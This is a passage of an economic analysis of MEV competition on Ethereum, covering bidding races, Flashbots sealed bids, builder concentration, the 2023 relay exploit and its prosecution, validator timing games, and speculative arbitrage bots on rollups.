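Much of the money that bots spent on racing went to somebody else, so it was not lost. In the November 2018 auction, for example, Bot A's operator paid a miner a fee of 0.0152 ETH, which economists call a transfer. Bot B's failed transaction, however, used computing time on every computer that processed the block, and it took up space that another user's transaction could have filled.

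Racing also uses up resources outside the ledger. Operators rent servers, pay for faster connections and employ engineers so that a bot acts slightly before its rivals. The money goes to suppliers, but they give up equipment or labour that could have done something else. A fee uses up only the computation it pays for, and the rest is a transfer. Even the base fee, which Ethereum now destroys, is close to a transfer, since a smaller supply of ETH benefits everyone else who holds it.

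Harm to bystanders can transfer value or destroy it. When bots bid up the price of block space, other users pay more, and miners or validators receive the difference. Some users give up on their transactions, and the value of those transactions is lost. The user in the earlier sandwich example got 20 fewer tokens, worth about 1.8 ETH, while the bot made 1.80 ETH. The sandwich therefore destroyed almost no value, though the user has good reason to object.

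Chicken looks worse by this measure. If only one driver commits, that driver gains exactly what the other loses, so the average loss from committing blindly comes entirely from crashes. No third party collects that loss.

### Competing for 1 ETH

Suppose two equally capable bots compete for a prize that both know is worth 1 ETH. The higher bid wins, but both bots pay what they bid. Economists call this an all-pay contest. Neither bot can settle on a fixed bid, because if Bot B always bid 0.4 ETH, Bot A would bid slightly more and Bot B would pay 0.4 ETH for nothing.

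Each bot therefore has to bid unpredictably. Suppose Bot B picks its bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 ETH equally likely. If Bot A bids *b* ETH, it wins with probability *b*, so its expected profit is *b* × 1 − *b* = 0, whatever it bids. Bot A can't do better than bidding at random in the same way, and neither can Bot B. Each bot spends half an ETH on average, so together they spend an average of 1 ETH, the full value of the prize.

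Adding bidders does not change the total spent. With *n* bots, at the balance point each bids *b* or less with probability *b*^(1/(*n* − 1)). A bid of *b* then beats all *n* − 1 rivals with probability *b*, so the expected profit is again zero. Each bot spends 1/*n* ETH on average, so together they spend an average of 1 ETH. Spending a prize's value on the contest to win it is called rent dissipation.

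Now suppose the bids are sealed and only the winner pays. Each bot would want to top any bid below 1 ETH, so both bid almost exactly 1 ETH. The winner pays about what the prize is worth, and the loser pays nothing. Neither makes a profit, just as in the all-pay contest, but here the money is a payment to whoever sells first place. The bots' spending in an all-pay contest may also be a payment, if they compete by offering fees.

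| How bots compete for 1 ETH | Expected spending | Validator receives | Used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed fees, only the winner pays | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | almost nothing |
| Fees, losers pay in full | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | computation and space for failed attempts |
| Faster equipment | 1 ETH | nothing | 1 ETH of equipment and labour |

Low bot profit alone therefore doesn't show waste. The median winner in Daian and colleagues' study kept 65 per cent of revenue, but that figure doesn't measure waste either, since the other 35 per cent went to miners.

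A bot's profit margin also depends on which block builders it works with. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) covers searchers who trade between centralised and decentralised exchanges. Those that worked with any builder typically kept 30 to 70 per cent of their revenue, while most of those tied to one builder kept 20 to 40 per cent. One searcher, which sent almost all its trades to the builder Titan, seemed to lose money because it paid Titan more than it earned. If one company owned both a searcher and a builder, it could run the searcher at a loss and be no worse off.

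Competition can leave part of the prize unspent. If two bots compete for 1 ETH and each bot's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed, each does best to spend a quarter of an ETH, leaving half the prize unspent. With *n* bots, total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* ETH, which approaches the full prize as more bots join. In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) model speculative transactions with free entry, so new bots join until none can expect a profit. They note that operators with better infrastructure may keep some profit in practice.

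### Why races move to whatever is unpriced

A rule that stops bots from paying for position can make them spend on speed instead. Suppose a trade earns 1 ETH for whichever bot arrives first, on a network that charges every sender a flat fee of 0.01 ETH and runs transactions in order of arrival. Arriving first is worth 0.99 ETH after the fee. Bots cannot offer that money to the validator, so they spend it on arriving sooner. If the network instead sold first place to the highest bidder, regardless of when the bids came in, the winner would pay nearly 1 ETH for it, and bots would have little to gain from a faster connection.

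Ethereum's gas auctions left a smaller gap of this kind, which bots exploited by using less gas per trade.

Validators also race over timing, which is unpriced. Each has a twelve-second turn to publish a block, and the block becomes more valuable the longer it can take in new transactions. The network works best if validators publish at the start of their turn, but Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* explains that they have an incentive to wait. If they do, other validators have less time to receive the block and vote on it, and nobody charges the late publisher for this.

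In the model by Wang and colleagues, charging more for early positions in a block can reduce the waste by lowering the number of speculative transactions.

### What the bots extracted and what they lost

The best-documented figure for fees lost on failed attempts comes from *Quantifying MEV*, published in early 2021 by Flashbots, a research and development organisation that aims to limit the damage from MEV. Flashbots scanned every Ethereum block from the start of 2020 for arbitrage and similar trades on eight protocols, and found 1.3 million transactions. Some had reverted. Others had first checked whether the opportunity still existed and stopped early when it was gone, which is cheaper. These failed attempts had cost their senders $4.5 million in fees.

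Total extraction over the same period was at least $314 million, including fees on failed attempts, which Flashbots counts as extracted value. Those fees made up about 1.4 per cent of the total. The failed attempts used as much gas as 4,500 full blocks, or about 16 hours of the network's capacity at roughly 13 seconds a block, in a little over a year. The share of capacity is far larger on rollups with low fees. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* reports that in early 2025 arbitrage contracts used over half of the gas on Base and Optimism, mostly for probing.

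The $4.5 million measures fees paid, and most of a losing bot's fee could be a transfer to the miner. In one auction that Flashbots describes, the winner made 16.7 ETH from an arbitrage and paid 12 ETH of it to the miner. A losing bot had bid 27,600 gwei per unit of gas. It stopped when it found that the price gap had closed, but still owed a fee of 1.18 ETH. The bid and the fee imply that its transaction used about 43,000 units of gas. At the average price at the time, 94 gwei, another user would have paid about 0.004 ETH for the same space. By that measure, more than 99 per cent of the loser's fee was a transfer.

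Bots as a group can even pay more than the prize is worth. In another of the Flashbots cases, a bot attempted a liquidation, in which a borrower's collateral goes to whoever repays the loan. The transaction ran out of gas and cost its sender 5.75 ETH. The next bot succeeded, collecting 4.125 ETH and paying 3.75 ETH in fees. The miner received 9.5 ETH in all, more than twice the prize.

Fees on failed attempts thus overstate the value of the computation the bots wasted. But they leave out what operators spent on servers, connections and engineers, which the ledger doesn't record. Operators could well have spent more on these than on the fees.

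The $314 million extraction total also has gaps. Flashbots did not aim to cover sandwich trades or arbitrage with centralised exchanges, and it left out several older exchanges where most of the extraction took place in early 2020. It later found that its first version had misclassified some sandwiches as arbitrage. The total is therefore better evidence of the scale of extraction than of the kinds of trade that produced it. Monthly extraction grew from $180,000 in January 2020 to $57 million in January 2021, but part of that growth came from the rising price of ETH. Measured in ETH, extraction grew 43-fold over the same period.

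Later totals cover different periods and types of trades, so one cannot simply add them up. In *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum*, Chi, He and colleagues (2024) report around $675 million for the years before September 2022. They warn that the usual rule-based detection methods miss some extraction and wrongly count other trades as extraction. For arbitrage between centralised and decentralised exchanges, Mancino and Sevim report $233.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. Their figure is necessarily an estimate because only half of each trade appears on the ledger.

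These totals measure how much value was captured, and the division of that value has changed over time. Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, found that powerful miners more than doubled their earnings after they began taking private bids through Flashbots, while other participants' share shrank. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, put validators' median income from fees and builders' payments at 635 ETH a day in a sample from January 2024 to April 2025. Builders' payments made up 41 per cent of this, about 260 ETH.

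Mizrach and Yoshida also tried to measure harm to bystanders. They compared the order in which transactions reached the public mempool with their order in the block, and estimated how builders' reordering affected a transaction's chance of landing in the block's first quarter. To offset that effect, users would have had to pay an average of $0.21 more per transaction, or nearly $7.2 million a month in total.

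That figure is the price of buying back a position, which can differ greatly from the harm of losing it. Someone sending a simple payment loses little by being late in the block, and not all users can be in the first quarter at once. The estimate also leaves out the worse prices that sandwiched users get. Mizrach and Yoshida counted an average of more than one sandwich for every two blocks.

### Rewriting blocks to capture past profits

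Daian and colleagues warned in 2019 that MEV could harm bystanders in another way, by making the ledger less secure. When miners still produced the blocks, the network accepted whichever version of the ledger had the most computing work behind it. A miner could build a replacement for an earlier block, make the profitable trades itself, and keep adding blocks until its version overtook the original. Daian and colleagues called this a time-bandit attack. They also described a milder version, undercutting, in which a miner replaces a valuable recent block but leaves some of the fees unclaimed, so that other miners earn more by building on the replacement.

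Their evidence showed that miners sometimes had a motive. About 3.6 per cent of the blocks they examined contained a pure revenue trade, and the share rose to 6.3 per cent from January 2019. In 12,002 blocks, these trades accounted for most of the value a miner could have taken. The most extreme block contained an arbitrage worth 101.6 ETH, compared with the miner's ordinary reward of 3 ETH. The arbitrage exploited an error in an exchange's pricing formula.

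To show that an attack could pay, they gave a hypothetical example. A token rises from $1 to $3 in a day, during which traders buy a million tokens from an automated market maker. An attacker rewrites the day's transactions so that it makes all of these purchases itself, gaining $2 million. A website that tracked the price of rented computing power put the cost of overpowering Ethereum's miners for 24 hours at about $1.78 million, leaving a profit of around $220,000.

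The profit margin in this example is thin. The attacker has to sell a million tokens just after undermining the network they trade on, and at an average price below $2.78 the sales would not cover the rental. However, the example leaves out the block rewards the attacker would earn on its own version of the day's blocks.

No time-bandit attack on Ethereum has been confirmed since. A miner on the old network did replace competitors' blocks with its own, depriving them of their fees, but it was competing for mining income and did not redo old trades. Daian and colleagues had earlier seen no sign of miners colluding with arbitrage bots, although both could have gained, and wondered whether miners feared the consequences of exposure.

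The switch to validators in 2022 made the original attack harder, because an attacker now has to overcome the votes other validators have cast for a block. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) describes a way around this. An attacker finds the network address of the validator whose turn comes just before its own and knocks that validator offline, for example by flooding it with traffic. The attacker can then take the profit in its own block without rewriting earlier ones.

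The largest theft of this general kind also did not alter the existing ledger. In April 2023, a validator took $25 million from MEV bots by exploiting a weakness in the software used to extract MEV, as Blockworks' *Ethereum Validator Goes Rogue, Frontruns MEV Bots for $25M* reports. Flashbots developers then released a patch.

### Speed races on the London Stock Exchange

Races on stock exchanges are a useful comparison because they are almost entirely about speed. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for 100 pence when news from another market makes it worth 101. Other firms rush to buy it, and the seller rushes to cancel. Nobody can win by paying more, because the offer stands at 100 pence and the exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival.

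Ordinary exchange records contain only orders that changed something, so they leave out the losers of a race, whose attempts to buy, sell or cancel came too late. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages that included these failed attempts, through a formal request by the UK's financial regulator. The messages came from 43 trading days in 2015.

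The researchers counted a race when at least two participants sent messages targeting the same share at the same price and on the same side, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive at practically the same time, meaning that the second arrived before its sender could have learned what happened to the first. The time allowed between messages depended on how quickly the exchange was responding, and they capped it at 500 microseconds (millionths of a second).

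The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average gap was 79 microseconds. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth were unprofitable a second later. Six firms won 82 per cent of all races and also made most of the losing attempts.

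A failed attempt normally cost its sender a penny, so sending duplicates might have been profitable. Aquilina and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did this, and their best guess is that the exchange would easily have noticed. The exchange knows who its members are, whereas a bot operator on a public blockchain can open any number of anonymous accounts.

"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and $4.8 billion in stock markets worldwide in 2018. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. It extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange without adjusting for differences in how other stock markets work, and it excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

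These sums are the size of the prize, so they don't directly measure waste. If firms compete as in the all-pay contest, they will spend much of the prize on cables, microwave links and skilled staff. The rest is profit, which comes from the traders whose outdated offers they accept. Other investors also lose, because anyone who posts an offer has to charge a little extra to cover the risk of such trades. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races, for example by trading in batches, would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent.

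### How quickly does a price need correcting?

Some racing is useful because arbitrage corrects prices. Without it, the next buyer in the earlier backrunning example would have faced a price about 21 per cent higher than elsewhere. Finding such gaps takes work, so fewer people would look for them if arbitrage earned nothing, and prices would be less accurate.

The benefit of correcting a price depends on doing it before the next ordinary user trades, but a bot only has to beat the next bot to win the prize. In the London races, the first loser arrived a median of 46 microseconds after the winner. Without the winner, a rival would usually have corrected the price almost as soon. Few investors could have traded in between, so the last few microseconds of speed did very little for anyone but the winner.

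On Ethereum, a price correction only has to come before the next ordinary trade, which may be in the same block or several blocks later. The two bots in the November 2018 auction each got a transaction into the same block. If Bot A had not taken part, Bot B would have filled the mistaken order in that block anyway, so the other 83 bids did not correct the price any sooner.

Racing is easier to justify when a trader knows something that others don't. The informed traders whom Capponi and colleagues studied traded on news that the exchange's prices did not yet reflect, and without them the prices might have adjusted later. But a trade near the end of a block would also move the price. Informed traders pay for an earlier place to buy before someone else does.

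## Did sealed bids end the bidding races on Ethereum?

Sealed bidding reached Ethereum in early 2021, while miners still produced the blocks. In 2019, Daian and colleagues had expected sealed bids to become normal on networks where validators take turns, because bidders there know whose turn comes next and can send that validator a private offer. They also predicted that bots bidding in secret would each make a single offer worth nearly the whole prize.

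Sealed bids ended most of the visible bidding for some kinds of trade. Weintraub and colleagues found that only 5.6 per cent of sandwich trades between November 2021 and March 2022 went through the public mempool. But buyers of digital collectibles kept outbidding each other in public, and after September 2022 block builders began competing in a new open auction.

The prediction assumes that each bot knows it has a rival, but a bot that might be alone can bid less. Suppose two bots each have a nine in ten chance of spotting a trade. A bot that spots it could bid almost nothing and still win the one time in ten that the other misses it, so it will bid more only if doing so earns at least a tenth of the prize on average. Sealed bids should therefore reduce bots' profits most when every bot can find the same trades.

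### How the Flashbots auction worked

Flashbots opened a private channel between searchers and miners in January 2021, and a miner produced the first block with it on 11 February. An auction had four steps:

1. A searcher found an opportunity, often by watching the public mempool.
2. The searcher put the necessary transactions into a bundle, which had to enter the block whole and in a fixed order. A sandwich bundle, for example, contained the bot's purchase, the user's trade and the bot's sale. The bundle also contained a payment to the miner.
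3. The searcher sent the bundle to a relay, a server that passed it on to participating miners. Flashbots ran the only one. Other searchers could see neither the trade nor the bid.
4. The miner included the bundles that paid the most. A losing bundle never entered a block, so its sender paid nothing.

Under these rules, if the bots in the November 2018 auction had made hidden bids of 0.70 and 0.75 ETH for the prize of 0.79 ETH, the miner would have received 0.75 ETH and the winner would have kept 0.04 ETH. In the actual auction, the winner kept about 0.77 ETH, the miner received 0.02 ETH, and the loser paid for a failed transaction.

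Searchers had to trust the miners, who could read the bundles and copy the trades. Flashbots made miners promise not to alter a bundle and permanently excluded any that broke the promise, but Ethereum's own rules did not enforce it. Weintraub and colleagues argue that miners had little reason to cheat, because searchers kept so little profit that stealing it was not worth the risk of exclusion.

Miners joined quickly because they could take private bids and still fill the rest of the block from the public mempool. Participating miners had 61.7 per cent of the network's computing power by March 2021 and 97.6 per cent by May.

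### What happened to profits and gas prices

Weintraub and colleagues compared about 486,000 sandwich trades that went through Flashbots with about 534,000 that did not, using data from May 2020 to March 2022. The table shows average profit per sandwich.

| | Without Flashbots | Through Flashbots |
|---|---|---|
| Miner | 0.048 ETH | 0.125 ETH |
| Searcher | 0.13 ETH | 0.02 ETH |

When bids were sealed, miners earned on average 2.6 times as much from a sandwich, and searchers earned about 85 per cent less. The searcher's share of their combined average earnings fell from 73 to 14 per cent. This is roughly what Daian and colleagues had predicted, though the winning searcher still kept some of the money.

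The table doesn't prove that secrecy caused the whole change. Bots may have sent their most contested trades through Flashbots and their easier ones elsewhere. Also, many of the trades without Flashbots took place before it existed, when fewer bots may have been competing.

Weintraub and colleagues conclude that it made no sense for most searchers to keep using Flashbots for sandwiches. But a single searcher who returned to the public mempool would not have recovered the old profits, because rivals could see the trade there and copy it in a private bundle. Searchers as a group may have been better off with public bidding, even though each had a reason to bid privately.

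The evidence on gas prices is weaker. Weintraub and colleagues found that gas prices fell steeply in early April 2021, while miners were joining Flashbots. They conjecture that Flashbots had split the market in two, so ordinary users no longer had to compete with the bots' bids. Ethereum's fee reform, which introduced the base fee, can't explain the fall because it didn't take effect until August. A smaller upgrade in mid-April also came too late.

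Other changes could have kept gas prices low after April. Later that month, miners raised the amount of gas allowed in a block by a fifth, making room for more transactions. ETH lost more than half its value between mid-May and late June, and trading slowed. Gas prices began rising again in September, although nearly all miners still took bids through Flashbots. Weintraub and colleagues suggest that searchers were using Flashbots less by then, but they did not separate the effect of Flashbots from those of the other changes.

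Weintraub and colleagues describe the prices as the gas prices of the sandwich transactions. Those prices could have fallen even if other users were paying as much as before, because bots using Flashbots could pay the miner by direct transfer instead of offering a high gas price.

Reducing failed transactions could not have freed much space either, because by Flashbots' own count they had used only about 0.2 per cent of the network's capacity since the start of 2020. Weintraub and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis in which Qin and colleagues concluded that private channels do not reduce congestion. If sealed bids did make transactions cheaper for ordinary users, it was probably because users no longer had to match the bots' bids.

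Miners gained the most, and the evidence is strongest for their gain. People who only sent payments probably gained a little because they faced fewer bidding wars. Exchange users may have lost, because bundles removed the risk that someone else's transaction would come between a sandwich bot's two trades. Weintraub and colleagues conclude that Flashbots increased the total number of MEV transactions.

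### Fewer failures, but higher fees

Private and public bids also competed in the market for NFTs, which are unique digital tokens such as collectible pictures. In *Exploiting Unfair Advantages*, Bose, Das and colleagues (2023) searched the ledger up to April 2023 for cases in which one trader got ahead of another for the same NFT in the same block. They found 324,953 cases in five marketplaces, 98 per cent of them between rival buyers.

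| | Public mempool | Flashbots |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that entered a block | 952,783 | 13,694 |
| Successful attempts | 312,972 (32.85%) | 11,923 (87.07%) |
| Total fees paid to block producers | 13,826 ETH | 1,564 ETH |
| Fees per attempt | 0.015 ETH | 0.114 ETH |
| Fees per success | 0.044 ETH | 0.131 ETH |

Bose and colleagues write that traders using Flashbots paid 11 times as much per transaction as bidders in the public mempool, but their totals give a ratio of about eight, as the table shows. Per NFT won, the ratio was only about three, because bidders in the public mempool paid for so many failed transactions.

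Bose and colleagues could count only attempts that entered a block, and a losing bundle normally never does, so their success rates do not measure a bidder's chance of winning. If ten traders sent private bids for the same NFT and one won, the ledger might show one attempt and one success. Still, far fewer of the private attempts on the ledger were failures, so sealed bids reduced the waste from failed attempts that enter a block.

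Most NFT traders did not use sealed bids, however. Over 96 per cent of the winning transactions went through the public mempool. The bidding was fiercest between December 2021 and August 2022, by which time nearly all miners accepted sealed bids. In May 2022, one buyer paid 0.16 ETH for an NFT and 12 ETH for gas to beat seven rivals, then sold it the same day for 14.36 ETH. The gas fee was about 85 per cent of the gain before fees. In another contest, the winner had 223 rivals. Most of the NFT traders took part in only a few contests, so many of them probably weren't set up to send bundles.

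### Open bidding between builders

When validators replaced miners in September 2022, the auction split into two stages. Searchers still make hidden bids, but they now send them to builders. The builders then compete for the validator's block in a second auction:

1. A builder collects transactions from the public mempool, from searchers and from private services. It arranges them into a block and adds a payment to the validator.
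2. The builder submits the block to one or more relays, which check that it is valid.
3. The relays keep announcing the highest payment on offer, and builders respond with new blocks and new bids.
4. The validator asks for the best offer and signs the block without seeing what is in it. The relay then releases the contents.

Validators sign a block before seeing its contents because they could otherwise take the profitable trades for themselves and refuse to pay. Most of them take part in the auction through Flashbots' MEV-Boost program. Mancino and Sevim report that over 85 per cent of blocks came from this auction within two months of the switch. Canidio and Pahari (2025) report in *Becoming Immutable* that validators leave more than 95 per cent of blocks to builders.

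The second stage is more like the old gas auctions than sealed bidding. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024) classifies it as an open auction with rising bids. *Time to Bribe* (2023) counted an average of 1,850 bids per block, compared with 85 in the entire November 2018 auction. Canidio and Pahari report that builders may construct up to 5,000 candidate blocks for every one that enters the ledger.

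Losing blocks never reach the ledger and their builders pay no fee, but someone still has to build and check each one. In a sample studied in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?* (Pahari and Canidio, 2025), the relay took a median of 0.76 seconds to check a block. Builders also need fast network connections, because they see rival bids only after a delay and have to keep up with prices on other exchanges. So some of the spending on the race has moved from failed transactions to equipment, which the ledger doesn't record.

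The same sample tests the prediction that sealed bidders offer nearly everything. It contains 15,097 candidate blocks that builders sent to a relay called Agnostic during eight minutes on 3 December 2024. Two bots competing for arbitrage between Ethereum's exchanges and centralised ones accounted for about a third of the transactions. Canidio and Pahari worked out the bots' expected earnings from their fees.

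Suppose a bot buys 1 ETH on Ethereum for $3,600 and offers a fee of $2. It must expect to sell the ETH elsewhere for at least $3,602, or it would lose money. Canidio and Pahari applied this reasoning to the real bids and compared the results with Binance prices at the same moment. Both bots must have expected to trade at prices 0.01 to 0.016 per cent better than Binance's, because at Binance prices the fees they offered were slightly more than the trade would have earned.

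This is close to what Daian and colleagues predicted, but each bot seems to have had ties to a different large builder. When a bot pays a fee to a builder in the same business, the fee costs that business nothing. It still helps the builder win the block, though, and the builder then has to pay the validator.

### Why a few builders win most blocks

Three builders, Beaverbuild, Titan and rsync-builder, produced about 90 per cent of blocks between October 2024 and August 2025, according to *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026). Pahari and Canidio report that by November 2025 Titan alone was producing about half of all blocks. But mining had also been concentrated. Weintraub and colleagues found that two miners produced more than 90 per cent of the blocks that contained Flashbots bundles.

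The usual explanation is exclusive order flow, meaning transactions that only one builder receives. Suppose two builders have the same transactions, which pay 1 ETH in fees, and the first also has an exclusive transaction that pays 0.2 ETH. The second can offer the validator at most 1 ETH, so the first can win by offering slightly more and keep nearly 0.2 ETH. The shared transactions raise both bids equally and don't affect who wins.

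This advantage is self-reinforcing. A searcher who sends a bundle to only one builder will prefer the one most likely to win. That builder then gets more exclusive transactions and wins more often.

In Pahari and Canidio's sample, only 642 of the 5,576 transactions that entered the ledger were exclusive, but they paid 84 per cent of the fees. That share falls to 77.2 per cent if transactions nearly identical to ones sent to other builders do not count as exclusive. A larger study, *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024), found that exclusive transactions and bundles supplied 66.69 per cent of block value while using 19.6 per cent of the gas. It also found that 99 per cent of transactions extracting MEV went straight to builders, so searchers had almost abandoned the public mempool.

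Pahari and Canidio's percentages may be too high. They could see only blocks sent to Agnostic, which were 28.3 per cent of the blocks submitted to the major relays in the auctions they observed. Beaverbuild submitted 40.2 per cent of all blocks but only 9.4 per cent of those sent to Agnostic. A transaction that went to both Titan and Beaverbuild could therefore have looked exclusive to Titan.

Long-term deals explain little of this exclusivity. Senders who used only one builder accounted for 7 to 8.4 per cent of the value of exclusive transactions on the ledger. The rest came from senders who dealt with several builders but gave a particular transaction to only one.

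Ordinary users bear some of the harm. Canidio and Pahari found that 21 per cent of users' transactions were delayed because they appeared in candidate blocks but not in the winning one. Around 30 per cent of these delayed transactions had reached only one builder, which lost the auction. Twelve transactions stayed with one losing builder for two or three auctions before appearing in the public mempool, and a bot sandwiched one of them. Users gain nothing from sending a trade to a single builder, and many users' wallet software chooses the route for them.

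An attempt to open up the market has not yet changed it much. In 2025, Flashbots and Beaverbuild were promoting BuilderNet, a builder they run together. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* found that BuilderNet received almost the same mix of transactions as Beaverbuild.

Even so, Mancino and Sevim estimate that validators get about 90 per cent of the profits they share with builders. The concentration matters more for control of the ledger's contents, since three businesses decide which transactions most blocks contain.

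### The 2023 relay exploit

A validator that takes a block from a relay commits to it by signing it before seeing its contents. The signature is binding because a validator that signs two different blocks for the same turn loses part of its deposit and its place in the network. In April 2023, this penalty did not deter the operators of one validator, who stood to take $25 million from other people's bots. Their deposit was 32 ETH, then worth less than $60,000.

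The operators began by offering trades that looked profitable to sandwich. The bots responded with bundles that would buy certain tokens before each of these trades and sell them afterwards. When the operators' validator had its turn, it signed for a block containing the bundles, and a bug in the relay let the operators obtain the contents while they could still publish a different block. The operators published a block in which the bots' purchases went through, but then sold their own tokens at the higher prices, so the bots could no longer get their money back by selling.

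The bots' owners had relied on bundles being all or nothing, but only the builders and relays enforced that rule. Under Ethereum's own rules, each transaction in a bundle was valid by itself, so anyone who obtained the bundle early could use the purchase without the sale.

US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud and related offences in May 2024. A jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both men on 16 November 2026. She ruled that prosecutors had not shown that the brothers made a material misrepresentation. She also noted that they had not traded on a regulated market whose rules forbade such conduct.

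The brothers' validator had put false values into the block header it signed. But Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, reports that these values did not affect the relay's behavior, so the exploit depended only on the bug. Judge Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or broken other laws. After the acquittal, bot owners cannot count on US fraud law to protect them from a similar exploit and must rely on better software and on penalties large enough to deter validators.

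### Waiting as long as possible to commit

Unlike agents in a commitment race, validators have an incentive to commit late. A validator is bound once it signs a block, and while it waits, builders keep adding new trades and raising their bids. Signing early brings no advantage, because no one gives way to a validator that has already committed.

The other validators vote four seconds into the turn, which limits the delay. If a block arrives too late, it may get too few votes, and the validator that published it then earns nothing from it. A validator therefore does best to publish as late as it can without a serious risk of missing the vote.

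*The cost of artificial latency in the PBS context* (2023) estimated how much validators gain by waiting, using 1,000 simulations in which they delayed by up to 0.95 seconds. The median gain was 1.28 per cent of the MEV in the block, but in the best 5 per cent of cases it was about 24 per cent or more. Such large gains can occur, for example, when prices jump on another exchange.

Much of this gain comes at the next validator's expense. Suppose new trades add 0.01 ETH of value every second, so each twelve-second turn is worth 0.12 ETH. A validator that waits one extra second collects 0.13 ETH and leaves 0.11 ETH for the next, unless the next one also waits. If all of them wait one second, each collects 0.12 ETH again, but every block is more likely to miss the vote.

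*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) describes delay by validators as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each validator gains by waiting but all would do better if none did. The problem is worse on networks that start the next turn as soon as a block is accepted, because every delay there also slows the validators' ordinary rewards. The paper proposes paying more for blocks that arrive early, but the network would have to rely on validators to report how long each block took, and they might lie.

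Deliberate delays seem to have become common only after researchers showed they were profitable. *Time Is Money: Strategic Timing Games in Proof-of-Stake Protocols* found in 2023 that validators could earn more by waiting, but that most late blocks at the time came from slow signing. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) reports that some large operators now wait on purpose. One of them, Kiln, missed more turns than any other operator. Others had adjusted their timing so they rarely missed a turn.

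### Building the auction into Ethereum

Validators and builders currently depend on relays because neither side trusts the other. EIP-7732, a proposal included in the Glamsterdam upgrade, would have Ethereum itself enforce their deal. A builder would put down a deposit and sign an offer. The validator would commit to the offer, and the builder would then publish the block's contents. A builder that failed to publish them would still owe the payment it offered. Relays could continue to operate, but validators and builders would no longer need them for the exchange.

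The upgrade still has no date for the main network, according to Cryptured's *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet* (2026), so there are no results from real auctions. Chowdhary reported that developers had planned to start the public test on 26 October, but they later moved it to December.

Removing the need for a relay would not stop builders from competing for MEV. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) models how an auction affects the chance that the winning block contains a profitable MEV trade. If a share *θ* of candidate blocks contain such a trade, and each of them is *ω* times as likely to win as a block without one, that chance is *ωθ*/(*ωθ* + 1 − *θ*). For example, if half the blocks contain MEV and are twice as likely to win as the others, the chance is two in three, compared with one in two without an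 auction.

This comparison is weak evidence of what the upgrade would change, because almost every block on Ethereum already goes through an auction. Even after the upgrade, searchers could send their trades to a single builder, so a builder with valuable exclusive transactions could still outbid the rest.

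## Why do bots on cheap networks act before they know there is a profit?

Builders on Ethereum discard most losing bids before they reach the ledger, but on most rollups failed attempts go into the blocks and are far more common. According to figures from Wu and Öz, bots on Base made about 46 failed attempts for every successful arbitrage between June 2025 and February 2026. In most of these failures, the bot had sent its transaction without knowing whether there was a trade to make. In only a few had it already found a trade and then lost it to a rival.

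### Sending first and searching later

Some bots search for a profit before they send a transaction. They read the latest prices, work out a profitable route on their own computers, and include the route in the transaction. Other bots, like Bob in the bookshop example, send the transaction first and leave the search to a smart contract, which reads prices from several exchange pools while it runs.

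*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* describes two transactions that called the same contract on Base with the same command. In the first, the contract checked prices in several pools and made no trade. In the second, it found a price difference, bought a token called TYBG, and resold it at a profit. The sender gave no sign of expecting a different result the second time.

Bots that send transactions before they know there is a profit can therefore send the same instructions repeatedly. On Ethereum, the largest arbitrage bots almost never sent the same instructions twice. But on Optimism, a rollup built with the same software as Base, one bot sent identical instructions nearly eight million times and made a trade in 8,251 cases, about one in a thousand.

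Atomic arbitrage suits this method because one transaction can find the trade and complete it. The method doesn't suit arbitrage with a centralised exchange, which depends on prices that a smart contract can't read directly. Bots also probe for loans they can liquidate, but such loans are rarer than price gaps.

Private mempools are one reason bots send transactions before they know there is a profit. On Base, the sequencer keeps pending transactions private, so if a user's purchase pushes up a token's price on one exchange, other traders learn of it only after it has run. A speculative transaction that runs a moment later can take the profit before anyone who waited to see the purchase has responded. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* treats this as the root cause, because a bot can react to the newest prices only if its transaction is already on its way.

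The effect of fast blocks is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that fast blocks encourage speculation because a bot has too little time to read new prices, find a trade and send it before the next block. That is plausible when comparing rollups with Ethereum, which has twelve-second blocks. But among rollups, Arbitrum had blocks of about a quarter of a second and much less speculation than Base or Optimism, which had two-second blocks. Wu and Öz point out that frequent updates also help bots that look for a trade before sending a transaction, because the prices they read are less out of date when the transaction runs.

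### When is a blind attempt worth its fee?

Low fees matter most. Ignoring the cost of equipment, a speculative transaction is worth sending if

chance of success × prize ≥ gas per attempt × price per unit of gas.

The table applies the rule at four gas prices, assuming a $1 prize, an attempt that uses 300,000 units of gas, and an ETH price of $2,500. The Ethereum gas price comes from the earlier example of a simple payment. The Base and Optimism gas prices are the medians that arbitrage bots paid in early 2025, according to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*.

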